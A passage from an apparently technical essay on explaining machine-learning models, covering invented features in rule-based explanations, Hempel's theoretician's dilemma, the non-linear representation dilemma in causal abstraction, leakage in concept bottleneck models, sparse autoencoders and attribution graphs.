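where *n* is the number of rules, *m* the number of templates that a rule may follow, *p* the number of available terms and *j* the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number by 32. Two rules allow about a thousand possibilities, four allow about a million, and seven allow 34 billion. Ai and colleagues conjecture that each population has a limit, and that rules beyond it do harm because people pick up only fragments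 of them.

The effort of applying an explanation's rules is measured by the number of symbols a reader has to go through to reach an answer. A board position counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. The conjecture is that an explanation can help only if this number is lower than the number for solving the problem directly, using only the rules of the game.

The conditions match the results. For a win in one move, the program's rule is the same as the direct solution, so it saves no effort. For a win in two, counting pairs takes less effort than imagining the opponent's replies, and the strategy needs only two rules. Counting pairs also saves effort in the three-move strategy, but that strategy grows to seven rules after unfolding, which Ai and colleagues consider too many.

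However, they inferred the limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies rather than fixing it in advance. These descriptions rarely covered more than two rules in the online sample or four among the students. Since one strategy had two rules and the other had seven, any limit from two to six would have fitted. The harm was observed in a single result, and the window is a plausible explanation that still needs to be tested on new tasks with limits set in advance.

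The trial shows that a long explanation can do harm, but it did not test whether invented features would have prevented that harm. The seven-rule strategy contains the two-rule strategy as a part and could have referred to it by name. However, Ai and colleagues unfolded the learned rules before turning them into text and pictures, and no group saw a version with named parts. The researchers do propose breaking complex strategies into short explanations of sub-goals and teaching these first.

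### The order of teaching

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested a version of that proposal on people with no programming background. In one task, participants used a balance scale that compares two pieces of fruit at a time to merge two groups, each already ordered by weight, into a single ordered row. In the other, they sorted an unordered group. Merging is a component of merge sort, an efficient sorting method, and the program that produced the explanations first learned a definition of merging, then used it to learn to sort.

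People who learned merging before sorting understood sorting better than people who learned sorting first. Some of them rediscovered strategies that divide the fruit into smaller groups and combine the results. Those who had also seen explanations adapted their strategies in ways that performed better.

For a structured explanation, this suggests teaching the definitions before the top rule that depends on them. The reader then already knows the invented features when she reaches the top rule, so terms that were private for her have become public. The alien experiments put the definitions above the rules that used them, but readers saw both on the same screen and had only one practice question, whereas the participants who learned to merge had a whole training stage for that one concept.

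## What an invented feature means: definitions, names and empty explanations

Learning a definition before the rule that uses it is only worth the effort if the definition does some work. In this explanation it does none:

```
eastbound(x) ← G(x)
G(x) ← short_car(x), closed_car(x),
       three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)
```

The explanation classifies every train as the original four-condition rule does, and its top rule has only one condition. But someone who asks why a train is eastbound and hears "because it is *G*" learns nothing until she reads the second rule, which is the original explanation with *G* in place of "eastbound". In a comedy by Molière, a medical candidate explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. *G* is slightly better because its definition mentions something other than the result.

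The 2019 definition of a structured explanation allows *G*, although Srinivasan, Vig and Bain's algorithm excludes it by requiring at least two groups of conditions. The definition rules out invented features that only rename existing features, but it allows one that only renames the conclusion.

Requiring two groups doesn't help much. The definition lets groups overlap, so *A* could stand for "has a short car" and *B* for all four conditions, and *B* alone would cover the whole rule. The algorithm's groups can't overlap, but it can split a rule with ten conditions into nine and one, and the group of nine is nearly as empty as *G*. So how empty an explanation is depends on how much of the rule ends up in one definition.

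Fidelity can't reveal the problem. Relevance can't either, because *G* has the same relevance interval as the original rule. Compactness can, but only if the count includes the definition, which gives the version with *G* seven literals and the original five. Counting only the top rule would make *G* the best explanation.

### The theoretician's dilemma

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about terms for things that nobody can observe directly. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) asked why scientists use such terms at all if they want to connect observations to each other.

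His simplest example is about floating. The rule "Wood floats on water, iron sinks in it" uses only observable features, but it has exceptions: some kinds of wood sink, and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better law is that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is less than the liquid's. A hollow iron sphere that weighs 2,000 grams and takes up 3,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.67. Water's is 1, so the sphere floats.

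Hempel then restates the law without the new term: a body floats if its weight divided by its volume is less than the same quotient for the liquid. This restatement is an example of unfolding, and it predicts exactly as well as the original. The law improves on the rule about wood and iron because it combines weight with volume, and naming the combination added nothing to its accuracy.

The dilemma generalises from this example:

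1. The terms of a theory either serve their purpose, which is to establish definite connections among observable things, or they do not.
2. If they do, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them, so they are unnecessary.
3. If they do not, they are surely unnecessary.
4. Therefore the terms of any theory are unnecessary.

Some psychologists, including B. F. Skinner, had already argued along these lines. Skinner considered causal chains in which an observable event leads to an unobservable one, which leads to observable behaviour. He argued that if each link determines the next, researchers can study the behaviour as a function of the first event and avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions" into the unobservable one.

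The third premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second. Hempel grants the second premise for any term with an explicit definition, because the definition can always replace the term. Every invented feature in a 2019 structured explanation has such a definition, so the dilemma's conclusion is correct for these features if "unnecessary" means that the explanation could classify the same cases without them.

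### Craig's theorem

The second premise is less obvious for terms without definitions, but a theorem that William Craig published in 1953 supports it. The theorem applies to any formal theory whose axioms a machine can list. If the theory's vocabulary is divided into old and new terms, there is always another set of axioms that uses only the old terms and has exactly the same consequences in those terms as the original theory. A machine can check whether any given sentence is one of these new axioms.

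The construction is surprisingly simple:

1. List all the proofs in the theory, one after another.
2. Whenever proof number *n* ends in a statement *S* that contains only old terms, write down "*S* and *S* and … and *S*", with *n* copies of *S*.
3. Use these repetitive sentences as the new axioms. Each is equivalent to its *S*, so together they imply all the theory's consequences in old terms and nothing else.
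4. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, count the copies and look up the proof with that number.

The axioms that Craig's theorem produces are useless as a theory. There is at least one for every consequence, usually infinitely many in total, and no small group of them organises the rest. Writing them down also requires using the original theory, including its new terms. The theorem therefore shows that new terms are logically dispensable, but not that anyone could manage without them in practice.

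Recursive features have a similar problem, since removing "every car from this one to the end is closed" leaves a separate rule for each length of train. Even when the number of rules is finite, there can be too many to manage. The parity example grows from 18 rules to 512 without invented features.

### Why keep a dispensable term

One reply to the dilemma is therefore that invented terms can shorten an explanation, but this reply covers only the terms that do. Naming a group of conditions that occurs only once always makes the explanation longer, as the break-even formula showed.

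Another reply is that the term can be reused. Specific gravity also appears in the law for how deep a floating body sits. The share of the body's volume below the surface equals its specific gravity divided by the liquid's, so two thirds of the hollow sphere will be under water. Someone who learned the term for the first law can use this one without learning another term. An invented feature offers this benefit only if the reader will see more explanations that use it.

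Hempel suggested that new terms might be indispensable for inductive reasoning, in which the premises make a conclusion likely without making it certain. Suppose a theory contains just three laws: everyone with flu coughs, everyone with flu has a fever, and everyone with flu tests positive. A patient may have a cough or a fever for other reasons, so neither symptom logically implies the other or a positive test. Craig's construction would therefore produce only trivial axioms, such as "a patient who coughs coughs". Yet a doctor who sees a cough and a fever will expect a positive test because the symptoms make flu more likely, and removing "flu" from the theory would remove that reason.

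Philosophers were still divided over this suggestion in 1972. One objection is that the statistical statement "most patients with a cough and a fever test positive" supports the same prediction without mentioning flu. That is true once someone has collected the statistics, but the idea of a common cause may be the reason to collect them. This reply can't justify features with explicit definitions, because replacing each feature with its definition gives an equivalent rule that supports the same inferences. A good grouping may still suggest to a reader what to investigate next.

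In *On Hempel on Hempel*, Lutz quotes Hempel's later opinion that the account of scientific theories behind his 1958 paper was "misleading in several respects", though not strictly untenable. For explanations of predictions, the dilemma requires only a list of the terms available beforehand, which the background vocabulary provides.

### Definitions, partial definitions and examples

An explicit definition lets readers work out whether the feature applies in any given case. They should test it on odd cases as well as typical ones, especially if it contains an "if". Hempel discusses a definition by the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues, which says that a rat "expects food" at a place if the following is true: if the rat is hungry, has learned a path to the place and finds that path blocked but others open, then it runs down the path that points there. In standard logic, an "if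 … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so every rat that has never been in the maze counts as expecting food there. Similarly, under the rules of Zendo, a scene with no cones satisfies "All the cones are red".

Rudolf Carnap's remedy was to define such terms only for cases that meet the test conditions. Under those conditions, a rat expects food if and only if it runs down the path. For all other rats, the definition leaves the term's meaning open. This avoids the absurd result, but the term can no longer be unfolded because it has no full definition to replace it. The worry is now the reverse of the one in the dilemma, that a term which can't be eliminated may not have a settled meaning.

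Several rules can also fix the meaning of a term jointly, although none of them defines it. Suppose an explanation introduces a feature *N* with two statements:

- every train that is *N* has a short car;
- every train with a short car and a closed car is *N*.

These two statements don't settle whether a train with a short car and no closed car is *N*, since both would be true either way. If we add a third statement, that no train without a closed car is *N*, then *N* applies exactly to the trains with both a short car and a closed car.

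Logicians say that statements define a term implicitly when they settle it completely. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that every term with an implicit definition also has an explicit one. If any two situations that agree on all the old terms must also agree on the new one, then some formula in the old terms is equivalent to the new term. A reader could always substitute that formula for the term, although it may be long. To show that no explicit definition exists, it is enough to find two situations that agree on the old terms but disagree on the new one, such as two copies of the undecided train.

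Beth's theorem applies to first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over individual things such as cars. It doesn't cover recursive features that rely on the least model. For example, the two rules for `all_closed` can be read as stating exactly when it holds. On an endless train of closed cars, the rules are then satisfied if `all_closed` holds of every car, and also if it holds of none. In the least model it holds of none, because that model contains only derivable facts and an endless train has no last car to start from. First-order rules cannot require the least model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a definition in the old terms.

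A reader may also know a feature only from examples where it applies. Suppose that every train in the examples has a short car, a closed car and a triangular load, and that the trains have nothing else in common. The feature could require any one, any two or all three of these conditions, which makes seven possible definitions. If the reader then learns that the feature doesn't apply to a train with a short car and a closed car but no triangular load, only the four definitions that require a triangular load remain. Well-chosen counterexamples help a lot, but far more than four definitions remain if the feature may also involve "or" and "not".

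| How the feature gets its meaning | What a reader can check | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit definition | The answer for any case, by substitution | Whether the name suits the definition |
| Several rules jointly | Whether two cases could agree on all old terms and differ on the new one | Cases that the rules leave undecided |
| Examples only | Whether her guesses about new cases are right | Which of the fitting definitions is correct |

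### Names

A program that invents a feature usually gives it an arbitrary symbol, such as `inv` or `p1`. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such symbols make programs hard to understand and debug, especially when there are many rules, and proposes using language models to supply suitable names. According to the paper, no known earlier system did this automatically. In *ADVENT* (2026), language models drive feature invention itself.

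Renaming a feature changes neither the fidelity of an explanation nor its number of literals, so you can't detect a bad name from those scores. For the feature *A* in the train rule, the name "has a short, closed car" would be misleading, though it seems natural, because it suggests that one car is both short and closed. A reader who relied on the name would think *A* doesn't apply to a train with a short open car and a long closed one, although it does. A name can also be too broad, as it was for the students who took "ancestor" to mean "related".

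An adapted version of the fidelity calculation can test names. Participants see a name without its definition and say which cases it applies to, and the name's score is the share of their answers that agree with the definition. The test should include cases like the train with a short open car and a long closed one, because a bad name may score well on cases where every plausible reading gives the same answer.

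Machine-made names have their own problems. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) learns rules for playing simple games from recordings of a trained neural network. It starts with only two physical concepts, distance and direction, and divides their values into ranges. The resulting features have names like `Distance_[0,1)`, which are ugly but include the definition (a distance of at least 0 and less than 1). The system can then combine several rules for jumping into one feature, `SuffPred`, whose name doesn't show that it applies when the enemy is less than 3 units away.

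"Suff" stands for "sufficient". Sha and colleagues want these features to come closer to sufficient conditions for an action, so that a feature rarely holds when the player does something else. But they build the features by joining rules with "or", which can't reduce the number of cases where a rule holds and the player does something else. If the player sometimes ignores an enemy 2.5 units away, the combined feature fails there just as the rule for that range does. The "or" makes the feature cover more of the jumps, which brings it closer to a necessary condition, so the name describes the designers' aim better than the result. "Enemy nearby" would be a fair name for `SuffPred`, while "player in danger" would suggest too much, because the definition covers only distance and not whether the enemy can do harm.

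A fluent name can also make an invention look more original than it is. Ross King, who ranked the chemical terms for the 2019 experiment, discusses the history of concept-inventing programs in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of machines that automate research. He describes it as a central and still unresolved challenge for a machine to invent concepts "that were not explicitly specified by its designers". A feature with an explicit definition never adds to what the background vocabulary can express. "Enemy nearby" was already expressible once the designers had supplied distance, and the program picked out a useful range.

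### Reading any feature into any model

If definitions can be any length, an explanation can include any feature and still be perfectly faithful. Let *A* be something irrelevant, such as "has an odd number of cars". Let *B* be true of a train exactly when *A* is true and the model predicts "eastbound", or *A* is false and the model does not. Then the top rule "a train is eastbound if *A* and *B* are both true or both false" always gives the model's prediction.

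| *A* | Model predicts "eastbound" | *B* | *A* and *B* equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | True | Yes |
| True | No | False | No |
| False | Yes | False | Yes |
| False | No | True | No |

The last column always matches the second, so the fidelity is 1.0 for every model and every choice of *A*. *B* contains the model's entire behaviour and cancels *A* out, so the number of cars only seems to play a part in the explanation. If the model's inputs are ten yes-or-no features and *A* is one of them, *B* can even be defined in predefined features, though the definition may need as many as 512 rules.

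Looking inside the model might seem to prevent this. Researchers who do so often rely on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a complicated system works. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The theory's main safeguard is intervention. If part of a network stores whether a train has a short car and a closed car, then copying that part's values from one train's computation into another's should change the output as the algorithm predicts.

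The information may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which converts all the numbers in a layer into an equally long list of new numbers without losing information. They then swap some of the new numbers between two inputs, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

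Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this safeguard fails if the alignment map may be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
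4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can look up what the algorithm would compute for it. The third means that the map can always find activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map therefore does the algorithm's computation, much as *B* did the model's. The fifth assumption restricts the theorem to algorithms with the same outputs as the network, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network that sorts numbers could be interpreted as one that plays chess.

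The experiments go beyond that restriction. In one, language models had to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate feature, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second of the two named. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million had learned the task. Yet with a complicated alignment map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose parameters were still random.

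In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs either both matched or both didn't. Earlier work with linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, had found the comparison within each pair easier to locate in the first layers than in the third. With a non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it was still over 80% when the network was untrained.

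### How damaging the result is

The perfect match in the theorem is an extreme form of overfitting, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the sentence task, a map learned with one set of names worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this problem, because it would have used the same names.

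In practice, some algorithms could not be matched to the network. An algorithm that copies the first input and computes the answer from it stayed at about 50% on the matching task, even with the non-linear map. Further experiments suggest that the map was too small, so which algorithms can be matched to a network in practice depends on the map's capacity.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the sentence task, the accuracy of these maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as it should if the maps reveal what the model has learned. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have done some of the task. Linear maps may also miss features that a network stores non-linearly, as recent work suggests some networks do. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend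 deciding case by case.

I think the result is a serious objection to judging an account of a network by intervention accuracy alone, but not to causal abstraction that uses simple maps and demanding tests.

### Limiting the length of definitions

The same reasoning applies to explanations made of rules, where the chances are easier to calculate. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features and a neighbourhood of 20 different cases, and the model's predictions are as random as coin tosses. There is then no pattern to find, and any given rule has about one chance in a million of matching all 20 predictions. The chance that some rule matches them all depends on how many rules the explainer may choose from. In the first two rows, each condition requires one feature to be true or to be false.

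| What the rule may contain | Possible rules | Chance that one matches all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One to three conditions joined by "and" | 1,160 | At most 0.1% |
| One to ten conditions joined by "and" | 59,048 | At most 5.6% |
| Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" | 2<sup>1024</sup> | 100% |

A perfect match is therefore good evidence of a real pattern if the rule is short, but no evidence if the definition is unlimited. Even with a short rule, a match is weaker evidence in a small neighbourhood. With three neighbours, the average in the smaller carcinogenesis neighbourhoods, there are only eight possible patterns of predictions, and short rules can match most of them.

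Definitions therefore need a complexity limit that applies to the unfolded rule. If the limit applied only to the top rule, *G* would count as one condition and *B* could stand for 512 rules. The 2019 definition limits complexity by excluding "or", but it sets no maximum number of conditions.

A separate limit on the length of each definition would rule out the empty explanation. A limit of three conditions, for example, would exclude *G* and the group of nine in the rule with ten conditions. Alen Shapiro's rule that every chess sub-problem should need fewer than seven attributes had a similar effect.

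Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a strict one will reject some correct explanations because they are long. Researchers can avoid choosing a single number by reporting how fidelity rises as the limit increases. They can also run the same search on an untrained network or on shuffled predictions. If the search finds equally good explanations there, the ones it found for the trained model are weak evidence of what that model learned.

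## Predefined and discovered features in neural networks

Limits on the length of definitions apply to explanations of existing networks. Another way to keep explanations within a fixed vocabulary is to build the network around it, so that the network must compute every prediction from named features.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for knee X-rays and photographs of birds. They call the named features concepts. Their model has two parts:

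1. A network *g* takes the image *x* and computes a score for each concept, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space".
2. A smaller network *f* takes these scores, and nothing else, and makes the prediction.

The prediction is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the concept scores are the bottleneck. In the X-ray task, the model uses ten clinical concepts to predict a four-level grade of arthritis. In the bird task, it uses 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, to predict which of 200 species is shown.

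An explanation like "severe arthritis, because the joint space is narrow and there are bone spurs" is unstructured, since radiologists used both terms before anyone trained the model. But the vocabulary supplies only the names and labelled examples. It doesn't define a bone spur in terms of pixels, so the model's "bone spur" feature is a function learned from those examples.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, *f* learns from the scores of a finished *g*. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

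$$\text{error on the task}+\lambda\times\text{error on the concepts}$$

where a small *λ* gives the concepts little weight.

| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points. The X-ray task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The sequential bottleneck needed about a quarter of the X-ray data to match the ordinary network.

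Koh and colleagues also tried to find the same concepts in the ordinary network after training. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values, fitted to labelled examples of a concept. On birds, the probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. So if we know which concepts an explanation will need, it helps to train the network on them from the start.

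### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change the bone spur's score, and *f* then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Corrections worked best after independent training, because *f* had learned from true values. After joint training, they did not always help. An X-ray model with a *λ* of 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after. The joint bird model, the most accurate of the three bottlenecks, did not benefit from corrections either. Koh and colleagues partly attribute this to the makeshift way they set its scores. A version that was easier to correct misclassified 22.4%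 of birds, compared with 19.9% for the original.

Koh and colleagues point out that the bird results are optimistic. The simulated expert never made mistakes, and every bird of a species had the same attributes, so a corrected attribute gave more information about the species than a real observation would.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. For the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one concept typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, including from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. This shows that the classifier responds to the words in the caption. But the researchers chose each concept by looking up the correct class, which a user wouldn't know, so users' corrections could easily help less.

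### Leakage

A concept score is usually a number such as 0.83, and it can carry information beyond the named concept. Researchers call this leakage.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. A network had to predict whether a digit was odd or even using only its scores for the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a predictor given those true values could only guess. The network given the scores was right 69% of the time.

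The concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward encoding the answer. Its scores still carried that information because they depend on how much an image looks like a four or a five. A nine resembles a four more than a zero does, so its score for "is a four" will tend to be higher. The scores therefore record roughly where each image lies among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that an image's position along a single line, the direction in which the images vary most, predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

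*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

where *y* is the answer, *c* the yes-or-no concepts and *ĉ* the scores. *H* is uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives the amount of uncertainty about the answer that the scores remove for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values. In the digit experiment, those values leave one full bit of uncertainty. A predictor that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

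Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary lacks a concept that matters. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. The best possible AUC from the true signs of two numbers alone is 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have encoded the third number's sign. An explanation that mentioned only the two named concepts would omit that sign, which affects the answer as much as either of them.

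*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version of the problem. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may store clues about this in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase those clues.

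Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes checking for it by training one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the scores contain information that the true labels don't.

### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

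The obvious remedy is to round every score to "yes" or "no", but this discards the model's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to avoid this loss. Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage if it uses rounded concepts and independent training, because *f* has then learned only from true labels.

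Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about rounding, because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the data. Ten such concepts can divide the images into as many as 1,024 groups, and a network can learn the most common answer in each group. This would not be leakage under the formula above, because the yes-or-no values themselves contain the information. But it does show that good predictions don't prove the concepts are relevant.

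They also tested two other remedies for leakage. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept did not work reliably, because the unit often failed to represent that concept and sometimes carried information about the named ones. Training the concept representations to be uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, even though *x* determines *x*².

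*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. Real concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only named concepts will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves each named concept in a part of the model that users can still correct.

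He tested this on the bird task with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed units in addition to the named ones, and its training penalised mistakes that remained after all the named concepts had been set to their true values. It identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. It predicted the named concepts almost as well as the independent bottleneck did, and correcting them still improved its accuracy. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units for each species were also among the top five in the independent bottleneck, compared with 4.5 between two independent bottlenecks with different random starting values.

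This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to prevent corrections. It is weaker evidence that the explanations remain adequate, because the top five weights show little of the combined effect of 500 other units, and much of the additional accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. This confuses fidelity with accuracy. The predictions of a model without leakage depend only on its named concepts, so an explanation in those concepts can have a fidelity of 1.0 even if the model is often wrong. Adding the 500 extra units makes the model more accurate, but an explanation in named concepts can no longer account for all of its predictions. The better choice depends on whether users mainly need accurate predictions or a complete explanation of them.

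### Units with written definitions

Leakage is possible because a concept's name doesn't determine how the network computes its score. In the compositional relational machines of Srinivasan and colleagues, which they described in a 2022 preprint and a 2024 journal article, every unit has a written logical definition that takes part in the computation. The value of unit *i* for a case *a* is

$$h_i(a)=f_i(a)\,g\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}h_j(a)\Big)$$

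where *f*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is 1 if the case satisfies the unit's definition and 0 otherwise. The rest is the usual calculation for a unit in a neural network, a weighted sum of the units below it passed through a fixed function *g*. The definition works as a gate, which blocks this number whenever the definition doesn't hold.

Each definition is built from simpler ones by joining features with "and" or by making two variables refer to the same thing, the two operations described earlier. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that these operations can build every feature that their language of relations allows. A reader can recover any unit's full definition by following its connections downwards.

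The design also rules out leakage, though the paper does not discuss this. Each unit's definition contains all the conditions of the units below it. If a unit's gate is open, all the gates below it must be open too, so the unit always receives the same numbers. Its value is either 0 or one fixed constant, so it conveys only whether its definition holds. The explanation of a single prediction can still be incomplete, because it shows only the most active output unit and the prediction may depend on several.

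These guarantees came with lower accuracy. On the ten cancer-cell datasets, groups of three such machines predicted the true class in 65% of cases on average, compared with 70% for an opaque network. The machines also started from almost 100 chemical relations that people had already defined in logic, and nobody has a comparable vocabulary for pixels or ordinary text.

One of these machines explains another model's prediction only if it makes the same prediction itself. On one dataset, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the share of cases with an explanation from 75% to 85% by using three machines and requiring only one to agree with the model. However, the dataset has two classes, so at least one of three coin tosses would agree with the model 87.5% of the time.

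### Sparse autoencoders

For large language models, researchers usually take a trained model and search for features in its activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a given input. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that converts the activations into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the basic form:

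$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

The list *h* contains the activations, and *f* contains the features. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The second equation rebuilds the activations from the features, and *ĥ* is the result. The weights *W* and *b* come from training, which minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term in the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, which makes it hard to train on. Training uses no labeled data and no predefined vocabulary.

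The loss has side effects that matter for explanations. Suppose the activations consist of one feature with strength *a*, and every feature's column in *W*<sub>d</sub> has length 1. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at

$$f=a-\lambda/2$$

so the penalty makes the feature too weak, and a feature with a strength below *λ*/2 disappears. Some reconstruction error is therefore built into this form of training.

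The penalty can also distort what a feature represents. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. A passage about a cat activates "animal", and a passage about a dog activates both. A sparse autoencoder could learn these two features, and the penalty for a dog passage would then be 2*λ*. It could instead learn one feature for "animal other than a dog" and another for dogs, whose direction combines the original two. This pair can reconstruct the activations equally well, but the penalty for a dog passage is only about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours an "animal" feature that is inactive for dogs, which researchers call feature absorption.

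Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can also end with different features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, as well as work by Thomas Fel and colleagues on a more stable method for vision models. This instability makes it risky to call the output of one run "the features" of a model. A feature that appears in only one of five runs may still be a real pattern in the activations, but the other four runs show that the activations can be reconstructed well without it.

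### Labels for discovered features

A feature learned in training has an index number but no name. Researchers usually label it by collecting the passages where it is most active and having a person or another language model describe what the passages have in common. Because the label is based only on the strongest activations, it may miss what the feature does when it is weakly active.

The test for names from the previous section also works here. People or a language model use the label to predict which passages the feature will be active in. But the result depends heavily on which passages are chosen for the test. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and its label fits 90 of those 100 passages and 210 others.

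| Prediction | Agreement over all passages | Active passages found | Predictions of "active" that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the label | 99.78% | 90% | 30% |
| Always "inactive" | 99.90% | 0% | None made |

The label applies to most of the active passages, yet it has lower overall agreement than a label that never applies. The last two columns are therefore much more informative for rare features.

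### An attribution graph for one answer

A discovered feature has an exact definition, since the equations give its value for any input, but that definition is long when written out in full. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that such features are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Tracing one feature back to the input can therefore produce an unmanageably large diagram.

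They use transcoders to get around this. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from themselves, whereas a transcoder takes the input of one component of the model and imitates its output, using a few active features. This makes the connections between features simple to calculate. If an active feature has strength *f* and adds *f* times a vector *d* to the activations, and a later feature reads the activations with weights *e*, the direct effect is

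$$f\,(e\cdot d)$$

*Circuit Tracing* builds on this with a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace parts of the original language model. For a given prompt, this produces an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the pieces of the input text and the possible outputs. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each node on the others and adds error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

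*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contains a well-known example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The graph has these main steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas.
2. These activate features for Texas.
3. The word "capital" activates features for capitals.
4. The Texas and capital features together favour the output "Austin".

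As rules, this is roughly

```
austin(x) ← texas(x), capital(x)
texas(x) ← dallas(x)
```

Unfolding `texas` gives the rule "answer Austin if the prompt mentions Dallas and asks for the capital", which agrees with the model equally well on this prompt. But the two versions are no longer interchangeable, because the one with `texas` also describes what happens inside the model. That description would be false if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

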